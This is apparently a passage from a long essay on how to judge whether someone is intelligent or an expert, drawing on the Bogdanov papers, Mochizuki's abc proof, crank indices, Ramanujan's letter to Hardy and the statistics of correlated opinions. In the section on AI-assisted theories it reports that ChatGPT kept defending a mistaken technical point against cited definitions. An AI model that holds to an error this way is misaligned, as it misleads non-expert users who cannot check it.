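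This test rejects too much if the listener insists on an observation that could refute the claim, since definitions and moral principles can be meaningful without one. It also lets in plenty of rubbish, such as "The moon will turn green on Friday."

Cohen suggested negating the claim to see whether it sounds just as good, a test that needs no cooperation from the speaker. "Awareness is *not* the recursive horizon through which information becomes present to itself" sounds as impressive as the original. Swapping "awareness" and "information" doesn't make it sound worse either. By contrast, "newborn babies do not require constant attention" is obviously wrong.

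The negation of the abc conjecture, that for some ε there are infinitely many exceptions, will sound as good as the conjecture itself to a listener who doesn't know number theory. Comparing a claim with its negation works only for judges who know enough to notice when one version looks wrong. Other judges should ask the speaker what would change if a small part of the claim were different.

The mathematician can explain why the ε is needed. Without it, the claim would be that only finitely many triples have *c* > *d*, but infinitely many do. Let *a* be 1 and let *c* be 9, 81, 729 or any higher power of 9. Then *b* is 8, 80, 728 and so on, always a multiple of 8. Since *d* includes the prime 2 only once, *b* contributes at most *b*/4 to *d*. The only other prime in *d* is 3, from *c*, so *d* is at most 3*b*/4 and therefore less than *c*. A listener can check that *d* is 6, 30 and 546 in the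 first three cases. By contrast, nobody can say what would change if the stranger replaced "horizon" with "threshold".

The final test is whether the important terms keep one meaning. The mathematician's *d* is the same quantity throughout, but the stranger may use "information" to mean signals in the brain in one answer and knowledge in the next. Each answer then sounds reasonable, but together they don't form a theory. Honest experts also use one word in several senses, as when "normal" describes a line, a probability curve or a group in algebra. A change of meaning is only a problem if the argument depends on the meaning staying the same.

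A speaker who passes all five tests has said something meaningful, but it may be false or someone else's idea. The mathematician at dinner explained another person's conjecture well, which a good student could learn to do in an afternoon.

### The Bogdanov brothers

Specialists can also find it hard to tell whether a text means anything. The twins Igor and Grichka Bogdanov presented popular science programmes on French television before earning doctorates from the University of Burgundy, Grichka in mathematics and Igor in physics. In 2001 and 2002 they published several papers about the beginning of the universe, some of them in the respected journals *Annals of Physics* and *Classical and Quantum Gravity*.

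In October 2002 a rumour spread by email that the papers were a hoax, like the nonsensical article that the physicist Alan Sokal published in a cultural-studies journal in 1996. The brothers insisted that they were serious. Their sincerity would matter a great deal on Frankfurt's account, but it made no difference to physicists deciding whether to read the papers, because a sincere author can write meaningless physics.

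Physicists who examined the papers began asking what particular sentences meant. The mathematical physicist John Baez picked out the brothers' claim that the plane in which Foucault's pendulum swings must line up with the singularity at the origin of the universe. Foucault's pendulum is a long pendulum whose direction of swing slowly turns as the Earth rotates. The big bang did not happen in any particular direction from the pendulum, so it is hard to see what the plane could line up with. Baez concluded that the papers contained the right buzzwords in roughly the right order, with no logic connecting them.

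Others were more lenient. Roman Jackiw, a distinguished physicist at MIT who had examined Igor's thesis, thought it contained ideas that might make sense, and a few physicists defended some of the work. But the editors of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* later said the paper they had published did not meet the journal's standards, and a report for France's national research centre found no scientific value in the theses.

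The papers drew on several specialized areas at once, which may explain how they passed review. A referee who knew one area could recognize its vocabulary and assume the unfamiliar parts made sense to someone else. The critics who did best asked how each sentence followed from the one before, a question a referee can skip when a paper looks like others in the field.

Such papers can now be written quickly. The mathematician Peter Woit of Columbia University, in *Various and Sundry* (2026), describes a physics paper whose authors acknowledged using AI to write it. It claimed to draw consequences for quantum field theory from a mathematical result posted on Twitter less than 15 hours earlier. Woit calls the paper worthless but "not obviously distinguishable" from many others in high-energy theory. He has criticized that field for years, and others would describe it less harshly, but the Bogdanovs'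 referees faced the same difficulty he describes.

### Mochizuki's proof

The mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University was a much stronger candidate for genius. He had solved a well-known problem in geometry in the 1990s. In August 2012 he posted four papers on his website on "inter-universal Teichmüller theory", which he had developed alone over many years, and claimed that it proved the abc conjecture. Very few mathematicians could read the work, which *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界* (鹭羽, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, puts at 500 pages.

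Three months later, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012) that a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. She concluded that the conjecture was still unproved, whatever the papers contained. Her rule is sensible for deciding what to believe, since nobody has time to study every 500-page argument, but poor for judging intelligence, because someone can be brilliant and bad at explaining.

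In 2018 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They left convinced that it failed at one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him, and he has not changed his mind. Much of Mochizuki (2025), *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, analyzes his critics' supposed misunderstandings. A journal run by his institute published the four papers in 2021, but most number theorists did not accept them.

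A group at ZEN University in Japan has since tried to settle the matter through Project LANA, which aims to translate the theory into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), which summarizes a progress report from July 2026, many members of the project still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. In particular, the papers don't clearly explain why two calculations are "tautologically equivalent", or equal by definition. The group suspended judgement on whether the step contains a real gap or its members had not understood the theory deeply enough.

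Woit reads the same report as confirming a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said it was. Wolfgang Keller, a reader of Woit's blog, disagreed and quoted passages in which the LANA group rejects part of Scholze and Stix's objection. They had objected that the parts of a diagram don't fit together. The LANA group agrees, but thinks Mochizuki's argument relies on a different condition, which is "not manifestly false" but which the group cannot prove. Woit, who described his opinion as that of a non-expert, answered that this changes little because the step still lacks a proof.

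The disagreement is about whether two quantities are the same, much like the test of whether a term keeps one meaning. But only a handful of people in the world can apply the test here, and even they can't rule out that they are the ones who are confused. Mochizuki is also working on a Lean version, and *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents Lean partly as a tool for communication, which is perhaps what the theory has most lacked.

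Still, Mochizuki's critics, unlike the Bogdanovs', could name a numbered step and say what was missing there, and outsiders who spent years on the theory ended up at the same step. People can agree on where an argument breaks down only if it has a good deal of definite meaning. With word salad, critics tend to complain about every sentence, because no sentence depends on any other. A layperson who can't read either work can still ask its critics where it goes wrong, and learn something from how specific the answer is.

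If software can check a proof, being unreadable is no longer a reason to doubt it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Garud (2026), in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben*, reports that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages if written for humans, and that Alpöge did not yet fully understand it. But he had posted it in a form that a computer can check, as TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) explains, and the teams behind the proof-checking software Lean certified it the next day.

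On 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, again working with Claude, had also proved the abc conjecture. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) notes that he had so far released only the statements of the results. In the Lean files, the placeholder "sorry" stood in for every proof, though Alpöge said the proofs would be out soon. When they are released, mathematicians will be able to check them without first settling what Mochizuki meant. A different proof of the conjecture would not resolve the question about Corollary 3.12, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

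Alpöge's version of the conjecture is bolder than the one the mathematician recited at dinner. According to 鹭羽, it includes an explicit formula for a constant *K*, which depends only on ε, such that *c* is always less than *K* × *d*^(1+ε). The original conjecture allows any finite number of exceptions, but a single triple of whole numbers that broke this bound would refute Alpöge's version, and anyone who could multiply could check the triple.

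## Quick filters and the talent they throw away

Most claims are harder to check than a single multiplication. A theory of consciousness or a fifty-page proof can take days to examine, and well-known thinkers receive far more of them than they could read. In *Who Was Ramanujan?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram describes a steady trickle of messages that make bold claims about prime numbers, relativity or consciousness with little or no support. He always puts them off, but tries to skim them eventually.

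Scott Aaronson, who studies the limits of computation, faced the same problem in January 2008. Several people had asked his opinion of a paper that claimed a fast method for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. He answered that reading every such paper would leave him no time for anything else. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, he asks how anyone can decide within ten minutes whether a paper is worth reading. If he is too strict, people will remember him for ignoring a genius, but if he is too generous, he will spend his life proofreading the work of cranks.

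Anyone in this position needs a quick filter, a rule for dismissing or accepting people before examining what they say. The listener at dinner uses one when asking what the stranger does for a living.

### Credentials

A degree or a research post means other people have already examined someone, usually for years and at their own expense. It is also harder to fake than a confident manner. Aaronson admits that he would take a surprising theorem more seriously from a leading researcher than from someone unknown, but he leaves researchers' names off his list because he sees the danger of elitism.

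Credentials mislead in both directions. Greenberg and M. (2024), in *How to Spot Real Expertise*, point out that some fake experts have very impressive credentials, while a few real experts taught themselves. Trained people also make false claims in their own field. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) gives the example of Gerhard Opfer, a German mathematician who announced a proof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Opfer's proof soon appeared to be unsound.

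### Signs of crankery

Other filters are based on habits that cranks share. John Baez, who later criticized the Bogdanov papers, saw many of these habits while moderating an online physics discussion group. He collected them in a half-serious scoring system for new theories of physics.

In *The Crackpot Index*, Baez starts every theory at −5 points and adds points for each offence. A false statement adds only 1 point and a logical inconsistency 3, but misspelling Einstein as "Einstien" adds 5. Comparing yourself to Galileo adds 40, as much as forty false statements, and a revolutionary theory with no testable predictions adds 50. This weighting makes sense for a quick filter, even if it seems unfair, because any reader can spot Galileo's name, while finding a false statement may require a physicist.

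The weakness is that most of these items measure manners. Someone with a good idea may be lonely and resentful, and a crank can learn not to mention Galileo. The Bogdanovs' papers looked like ordinary journal articles and would have escaped most of the items that carry the most points. Physics Forums' *The Science Crackpot Index and Bingo Game*, a similar list, gives 20 points for showing no mathematics and 20 for excessive mathematics without explanation, so its users still have to judge how much mathematics is enough.

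Aaronson's ten signs depend more on content. The easiest to check is that the paper wasn't written in TeX, the typesetting software that nearly all mathematicians use. He says this sign alone catches at least 60% of wrong claims of a breakthrough, though he knows of two important researchers who don't use TeX, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, and a reader immediately named a third.

The better signs require knowledge. One is that the argument proves too much. In a puzzle called 3SAT, the solver sets many switches to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. In 2SAT each condition involves only two, and computer scientists know a fast method for solving it. If someone's proof that 3SAT has no fast method would also work for 2SAT, the proof is wrong, and a reader can reject it without finding the mistake. One reader of Aaronson's blog recalled making this objection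 to an author, who replied that a crucial step of the proof didn't apply to 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast method.

Aaronson thinks the decisive sign is often that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He compares this to a friend blindfolding you in Boston, driving you around for twenty minutes and saying you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese signs, but you never crossed an ocean, so you are probably in Chinatown.

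This sign is also the hardest to apply. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists found a fast test for whether a number is prime, using fairly elementary mathematics. Their paper was correct, but one of Aaronson's readers thought it failed three of the ten signs, including this one. Aaronson disagreed because he saw a big new idea in the paper and a reason nobody had tried that idea before. The list didn't settle the matter for either of them, and they had to know the subject to judge the paper.

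The central argument of the paper on networks failed. László Babai, a leading expert on the problem, had put everything else aside to study the paper. Aaronson's filter let him skip it, but somebody still had to read it to find out that Aaronson was right.

### Knowing the field

Several of Aaronson's signs concern earlier work. He distrusts papers that build on nobody else's results, or that don't explain what stopped previous attempts. Greenberg and M. similarly recommend checking whether someone knows the undisputed facts of a subject, which is easier than checking who is right about the disputed ones. They also look for people who say openly when most experts disagree with them.

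The listener at dinner could ask which existing theory of consciousness is closest to the stranger's, and how its supporters would object to the new one. Someone who has worked seriously on the subject will usually have an answer. The filter doesn't work for people who had no access to the literature, and it also passes anyone who has read a lot of it but understood little.

The way someone argues is another clue. Correcting popular mistakes, such as the belief that memory works like a video recording, is weak evidence of expertise by itself. Real experts spend much of their time doing it, and people selling nonsense have less reason to, since their customers already hold the popular belief, but some of them promise to reveal what the experts are hiding. How each side handles objections is more useful. Even a listener who can't settle the question can notice when one side has a sensible reply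 to every main objection and the other keeps repeating a claim that somebody has already answered. Greenberg and M. look for people who present the strongest version of the opposing case.

### Ten thousand letters

Even a good filter can lose a lot of talent. Suppose a famous mathematician receives 10,000 unsolicited letters over a career, 10 of them from talented people. The mathematician's filter rejects 99% of the other letters, but also 5 of those 10.

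| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real talents | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Others | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 105 | 9,895 | 10,000 |

At an hour per letter, reading every letter would take about five years of full-time work. Reading the 105 that pass the filter takes less than three weeks, and about one in 21 of them is from a real talent, compared with one in 1,000 before filtering. The rejections are right 99.95% of the time, but they include half of the real talents.

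A mathematician who threw away every letter unread would make the right decision 99.9% of the time but would find nobody talented. The filter, which wrongly passes about 100 people, makes the right decision just under 99% of the time.

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote about this in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*. In his example, a security guard at a shop that hardly ever gets robbed investigates every noise, but it is always the wind, so the guard eventually stops getting up. The guard is still right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" painted on it would be right just as often. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this assumes the guard's only purpose is to detect robbers. A guard who never looks up from the crossword may still deter them.

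The guard will learn of the mistake when the shop is empty one morning, but the mathematician gets no such signal, because a rejected writer normally gives up or writes to someone else. Rereading a sample of the rejected letters doesn't help much. A random 100 would have only about a 5% chance of including one of the five lost talents, and for an even chance the mathematician would have to reread about 1,280, twelve times as many as the filter let through.

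Alexander also worries that several experts may all be using the same rule. After one rejection, a writer in this example has about a 0.05% chance of being a real talent. If three mathematicians with equally good but unrelated filters all reject the letter, the chance falls to about 0.013%. But if all three throw away letters from people without degrees, the chance stays at 0.05%, and anyone who counts their rejections as three separate verdicts will be too confident that the writer lacks talent.

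### Ramanujan's letter

Srinivasa Ramanujan failed most of the filters of his time. He won a scholarship to the Government College at Kumbakonam in southern India, but lost it because he worked on mathematics during lectures on English, history and physiology. He later failed the First Examination in Arts at the University of Madras, and in 1912 became a clerk at the Madras port.

Some people in India did recognize Ramanujan's ability. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy, in his obituary notice *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), quotes an account of R. Ramachandra Rao, a district official who loved mathematics. Rao called Ramanujan an intellectual giant and paid his expenses for a time. But Ramanujan wanted readers who could follow his work and began writing to England. H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, both at Cambridge, gave him no help.

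On 16 January 1913 Ramanujan wrote to Hardy, another Cambridge mathematician. Hardy had written that nobody had found a definite expression for how many primes lie below a given number, and Ramanujan believed he had a very accurate one. He told Hardy that he had completed ordinary school but had no university education, that he had worked in his spare time on a new path of his own, and that local mathematicians couldn't understand his "higher flights". A severe marker using Baez's index could give him 10 points for mentioning school, 20 for describing his long, solitary work and 20 for praising a theory he doesn't explain. Subtracting the 5-point starting credit leaves 45.

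The enclosed pages contained theorems without proofs. In *Ramanujan*, Hardy (1940) says he began by looking for anything he recognized. One formula was a known result of the French mathematician Laplace, and another had appeared in a 1907 paper. Two others involved a type of integral he was an expert on, so he thought he could probably prove them. He did, but with much more trouble than he had expected. Some of the infinite series were harder than they looked, and he concluded that Ramanujan must have more general theorems behind them.

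Then there were formulas that defeated him completely. They included this one, in which the fraction on the left continues for ever:

1 / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) × e^(2π/5).

Hardy had never seen anything like the formulas in Ramanujan's letter. He decided they had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. He also thought Ramanujan must be honest, since great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill.

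Hardy could judge work above his own level because the results in Ramanujan's letter varied widely in difficulty. He already knew some and could prove others with effort, so he could compare these with the ones he couldn't prove. A reader who could prove none of them would have had no basis for comparison.

The letters contained mistakes. Hardy calls one formula "quite untrue" and says that Ramanujan's work on primes was wrong in many of its results as well as its proofs. The expression that had prompted Ramanujan to write was much less accurate than he thought. Anyone who stopped reading at the first serious mistake would have rejected him.

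Hardy also checked his impression. That evening he went through the letter with J. E. Littlewood, whom he considered a better mathematician than himself. Before midnight they had decided the writer was a genius. Hardy then wrote back to ask for proofs.

Ramanujan's reply of 27 February gave few proofs. He said that if he explained his methods, Hardy would direct him to the lunatic asylum, since under his theory 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12. This is nonsense as ordinary addition, although mathematicians have a consistent way of giving that sum the value −1/12. Ramanujan asked Hardy to verify the results instead. Even someone with no idea where the continued fraction comes from can check that both sides of the formula come to 0.998136. Six matching digits don't prove the formula, but a bluffer would be very unlikely to produce them.

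In 1914 Hardy and a colleague brought Ramanujan to Cambridge, where Hardy talked with him almost every day for several years. Other mathematicians eventually proved the formulas that had baffled Hardy.

Hardy described his first reactions more than twenty years later, when he knew how well things had turned out. He wrote that a single look at the hardest formulas was enough, but at the time he consulted Littlewood and asked for proofs. We also know the story only because Ramanujan kept writing, and nobody knows how many people of similar ability stopped after two failures.

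### Who stays for the whole argument

Filters also affect who is left to give an opinion. Supporters of an unusual theory often complain that its critics haven't engaged with the arguments. The economist Philip Trammell explains how this complaint can be true even when the theory is wrong. People who find the first arguments unconvincing stop listening, so only those who were persuaded hear the rest.

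Suppose a theory depends on five steps and 1,000 people start listening. Each step convinces 80% of those who hear it, and the rest leave. The audience shrinks to 800, 640, 512, 410 and finally 328. Although 672 of the original 1,000 people rejected the theory, it seems to have unanimous support among those who know it best, because only those who accepted every step remain.

The believers also have a good answer to each critic, because most people accept whichever claim made that critic leave. Every objection therefore looks eccentric, although two-thirds of the audience had one. An abrasive author can strengthen the effect by driving critics away early, then pointing out that nobody has refuted the later chapters.

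The critics who left may still be wrong, since they never heard the replies to their objections. A true theory with difficult steps would also lose people. An outsider can learn more by asking how many people started, or by finding readers, such as referees, who had to finish whether or not they were convinced.

The same selection can happen around a person. If only admirers still go to someone's talks after a year, they may all agree that the speaker is brilliant, but their agreement is weak evidence of what a new listener would think.

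### Ruling people in

In another essay, *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), Alexander recommends losing less talent by looking for reasons to accept people instead of reasons to reject them. He imagines a box that produces scientific hypotheses. Half are false, and the other half are true and as important as relativity. He argues that the box would be the most valuable object in the world, because scientists could test the hypotheses and discard the false ones. He thinks it would be worth having even if only one hypothesis in a thousand were true.

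Alexander sees original thinkers as boxes of this kind. Isaac Newton discovered the law of gravity and looked for codes in the Bible. Linus Pauling, one of the great chemists of the twentieth century, thought vitamin C cured almost everything. Alexander thinks a person who notices patterns everyone else has missed will also see some that aren't there. Graham (2017) adds that biographies leave out most of the mistakes of famous scientists, so readers underestimate the risks those scientists took.

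Judging people's intelligence by their best work rather than their foolish remarks has a sound basis in probability. Suppose 90% of brilliant thinkers have said something foolish in public, and 99% of ordinary ones have. A foolish remark is then almost no evidence either way. Now suppose 30% of brilliant thinkers produce a deep, original result, but only 0.1% of ordinary ones do. Such a result multiplies the odds that a person is brilliant by 300. If one person in 1,000 is brilliant, the chance that this person is rises from 0.1% to about 23%.

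But a crank who makes enough claims will sometimes be right by luck. Someone who makes 100 wild predictions, each with a 2% chance of coming true, has an 87% chance of at least one success. If any success were enough, the rule would reward frequent guessing, so the success has to be something luck could hardly produce, like Ramanujan's continued fraction. Alexander partly accepts this objection, saying that 99 stupid ideas should make a reader more suspicious of the hundredth.

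Testing can also take a lot of time. One commenter on Alexander's essay had spent tens of hours checking some of one scholar's work, in a field close to the commenter's own. The commenter added that obviously false ideas do little harm, but subtly false ones may stay in a reader's mind. Another suggested leaving unreliable thinkers to a few "angel investors", people who have the time and skill to look through many bad ideas for a good one.

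Such an investor would need to read for nearly 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to find each talent among the 9,895 rejected letters, compared with 21 hours among the 105 that pass the filter. Few busy people would spend that long, though finding Ramanujan would have been worth more than a year of work.

Anna Salamon, who used to make Alexander's argument, raised a different problem. She regretted having encouraged people to listen to an acquaintance who had good ideas but also made bad arguments. She thought that listeners can't always protect themselves against manipulation, and that communities need a way to mark whose claims others can build on. Alexander replied that he had been thinking of books, and that charisma is more powerful in person. By 2021 Salamon had changed her mind about part of this. She apologized for her role in the acquaintance's exclusion, and wrote that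 people should share information about a thinker instead of discouraging others from talking to them.

It seems best to judge someone's intelligence separately from whether to trust them. A judge can conclude that someone is exceptionally intelligent and worth reading without believing their next claim.

### Theories written with AI

AI has weakened the filters that depend on style. In the electronics forum thread *ChatGPT*, a member called cmartinez posted the abstract of a "theory of everything" after trying to write it for 40 years. cmartinez wrote that the chatbot Grok had finally helped without laughing. The abstract proposes that all matter is trapped electromagnetic energy, in the smooth technical English of a physics journal. A reader using Baez's index would mark more in the informal introduction, which mentions the 40 years, than in the style of the abstract.

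Suppose AI leads ten times as many untalented people to write to the mathematician, and their letters look so professional that the filter rejects only 90% of them instead of 99%. About 9,990 of their letters now pass, along with the same five from real talents. Only one in 2,000 of the letters that pass is then worth reading, which is worse than the one in 1,000 the mathematician used to get with no filter.

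Some science forums now require members to label AI-generated text. The labels help only if people are honest, and they don't show whether a theory is any good. Rejecting all AI-assisted work would be simpler but would shut out people with good ideas who used AI only to improve their English.

Amateurs can't rely on a chatbot to screen their ideas either. The set theorist Asaf Karagila describes how ChatGPT kept defending a mistaken technical point, even when he cited the relevant definitions and theorems. Karagila knew enough not to be persuaded, but he calls the situation "bordering on dangerous" for people who don't.

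Mathematics now has a much better filter. In 2008 Aaronson dismissed the suggestion that everyone should write proofs a computer can check. He compared it to standing over an injured patient in the emergency room and pointing out that there would be fewer serious accidents if everyone wore a seat belt. AI systems can now write such proofs, so a mathematician could reasonably refuse to read any claimed solution to a famous problem without one. Software would check the steps, and a person would only need to check that the formal statement matched the claim in the letter.

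Experts must still decide what deserves their attention. Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, explains a distrust of AI-written code in Lean, the proof-checking language. Karagila had criticized an OpenAI paper on a problem in set theory without reading the Lean proof that ChatGPT had generated, and did not intend to read it. Some readers thought this justified disregarding the criticism. Lean's check settles whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians still disagree about whether they need to decipher such proofs or can move on.

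A correct proof is also weaker evidence of its sender's ability than it used to be. Hardy suspected that friends had helped Ramanujan with the English in his letters, but this didn't matter to him because the mathematics was Ramanujan's own. If Hardy received a similar letter today, the formulas might be just as remarkable, but he would have to question the writer to find out whether an AI system had discovered them.

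## What other people's admiration is worth

Hardy spent an evening going through Ramanujan's letter with Littlewood before deciding that Ramanujan was a genius. The listener at dinner has no formulas to check, only two friends who say the stranger is a genius. A listener who takes the friends' admiration as evidence that the stranger deserves it is relying on social proof.

Relying on other people's admiration is often reasonable. The friends may have talked to the stranger for longer or know more about the subject. Even friends who know no more than the listener can help, because their separate mistakes partly cancel out, as they did when the sixteen women rated men on video.

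A second friend's praise for a stranger is further evidence only if the two friends formed their opinions at least partly independently. If the second friend called the stranger a genius because the first one did, the listener has learned nothing more about the stranger.

### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none they trust enough to use, and has no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who can assess the two experts (including degrees and other credentials), signs of bias, and track records.

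Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because they depend largely on claims that only experts can check. The novice can still infer which of two experts probably knows more from how well each answers the other's objections. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice judges the performance rather than the argument itself. He warns that a trained debater can give quick, smooth answers without knowing much.

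Bias is often easier to detect. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. Some of that gap could arise because companies choose to test their most promising drugs. Even so, a novice who knows that only one of two experts stands to gain has a reason to prefer the other. A bias that everyone in a field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect.

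Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a novice can often check whether a prediction came true even if they could never have made it themselves. He is most sceptical about simply counting how many experts are on each side.

### A guru and a thousand followers

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who already knows the guru's opinion gets no further evidence for it by hearing that a thousand followers share it. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but they would have agreed even if the guru had been wrong. The same applies to a rumour heard from four people who all got it from the same source.

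The argument can be put in terms of probability. Suppose the first friend has already called the stranger brilliant. What the second friend's agreement adds depends on the ratio

P(second agrees | first says so, and it is true) / P(second agrees | first says so, and it is false).

If the ratio is 1, the agreement adds no evidence. A friend who goes along with the first person 80% of the time, whether that person is right or wrong, has a ratio of 1 despite sometimes disagreeing.

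For example, suppose the listener starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that the stranger is brilliant. The first friend praises 60% of the brilliant people they meet and 10% of the others. Hearing this friend's praise should raise the listener's estimate to

(.1 × .6) / (.1 × .6 + .9 × .1) = 40%.

The second friend's praise raises the estimate to 80% if they are equally good at judging and formed their opinion separately, but leaves it at 40% if they only repeat the first friend. Praise from a friend who listens to the first one's reasons and sometimes objects raises it by less. If this friend agrees with 90% of the first friend's correct praise and 60% of the mistaken praise, the estimate rises to 50%.

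People don't have to work in complete isolation for their agreement to count. Goldman gives the example of someone who hears another person's reasons, looks for problems with them and agrees only after resolving those problems. Littlewood saw the same letter as Hardy and discussed it with him, but he could have found a mistake that Hardy had missed.

A large group can therefore be weaker evidence than a small one. Goldman says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he still wouldn't advise a novice to side with the creationists, because he thinks their beliefs depend more on a few leaders. But a novice who knows nothing about how either group forms its beliefs can't use this reasoning, and Goldman accepts that novices often have little evidence about this.

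When obedient followers agree with the guru about consciousness, their agreement is no further evidence about consciousness, but their decision to follow this guru may be evidence about the guru. If ten neuroscientists chose the same thinker, that is good evidence of the thinker's ability if each compared several thinkers first, but not if each joined because the others had.

### Replies to Goldman

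The philosopher John Pollock suggested a more generous rule to Goldman. On his rule, a novice should assume that experts' opinions are independent unless the novice has a reason to think otherwise, and can then count experts after all. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often take their views from the same third person, even if they never influence each other directly. His answer is even more convincing for judgements of intelligence, since people who know the same person tend to know each other.

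Others doubt that novices can solve the problem at all. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Goldman and his successors were right that novices can't settle the dispute themselves, because the experts have a significant advantage from their training. But the paper recommends abandoning the problem, on the grounds that the proposed solutions won't reliably leave novices with a better justified opinion. That advice is hard to follow for a patient whose two surgeons disagree, but easier for the listener at dinner, who doesn't have to decide whether the stranger is a genius.

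In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi questions whether experts deserve special trust. He cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts suffer from much the same biases. This matters for predictions, such as whether a new company will succeed, but much less when the expert can check the answer, as Hardy and Littlewood could with some of Ramanujan's formulas.

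### Averaging ten opinions

The cost of shared opinions can also be calculated for ratings. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give a formula that Robin Hogarth published in 1978 for the accuracy of an average:

R = r√J / √(1 + (J − 1)c).

Here J is the number of judges, r is the average accuracy of a single judge, c is the average correlation between two judges' ratings, and R is the accuracy of the averaged ratings. Adding judges increases both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and the more the judges agree with one another, the faster the bottom grows.

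Suppose each judge has an accuracy of .3. If the ratings of ten judges correlate .4 with each other, their average has an accuracy of

.3 × √10 / √(1 + 9 × .4) ≈ .44.

The average of ten judges' ratings would pick the more intelligent of two people about 65 times in 100, compared with 60 for a single judge. If the judges copy one another until their ratings correlate .9, the accuracy of the average falls to about .31, and the other nine opinions add almost nothing to the first.

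When strangers judge intelligence, a correlation of .4 between their ratings is realistic. The sixteen women's results were .22 individually and .34 together, and the formula gives that increase if their ratings correlated with one another at about .38.

The judges' ratings will correlate a little even if the judges share nothing except some ability to see the truth. If each judge has an accuracy of .3, their ratings will correlate at .3 × .3 = .09. Any correlation above that comes from something else they share, such as gossip or a prejudice about accents.

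| Number of judges | Sharing only the truth (.09) | Ratings correlate .4 | Ratings correlate .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .30 | .30 |
| 2 | .41 | .36 | .31 |
| 5 | .58 | .42 | .31 |
| 10 | .71 | .44 | .31 |
| 100 | .95 | .47 | .32 |

A less accurate judge can therefore be more useful to ask. Suppose the listener has already asked one friend, whose accuracy is .3. Adding a second friend who is equally accurate, but whose judgments correlate .9 with the first friend's, raises the accuracy to only .31. Adding an outsider with an accuracy of .2, whose errors are unrelated to the first friend's, would raise it to .34.

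Copying can make individual judges more accurate. The figure of .31 assumes that each judge's accuracy stays at .3. If all ten instead discussed the stranger and adopted their average rating, each would have an accuracy of .44. The listener could then get the benefit of all ten by asking any one of them, but would gain nothing by asking the other nine.

Experts often agree closely even when they don't copy each other. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of .76 to .79 in medicine and .82 to .96 in economic modelling. They explain that experts tend to have similar training and use the same information. Some of this agreement may simply reflect skill, since two judges who each had an accuracy of .9 would have to correlate at least .62. But an outsider who sees only the agreement can't tell skill from a shared mistake. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert panels whose forecasts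 researchers could later check, and found that agreement within a panel did not predict its performance.

Asking several chatbots runs into the same difficulty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, explains that such a panel can be misleading because averaging removes the random part of each judge's error but leaves the bias they share. The panel becomes more consistent without becoming much less biased.

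### Songs and murder statistics

The formula shows what happens if people's opinions become more alike, but not how easily they do. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how easily this happens in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using 48 songs by unknown bands. Across two experiments, 14,341 people visited a website where they could play and rate the songs and download the ones they liked.

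Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which all started at zero.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs were further ahead in downloads, and the unpopular ones further behind, than among the people who chose alone. Success also became less predictable, because the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. But even when people could see the counts, the songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well.

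Someone who saw only one of these worlds could easily think the leading song had won on merit. It had the most downloads, and nothing would show that another song might have won if a few early visitors had chosen differently.

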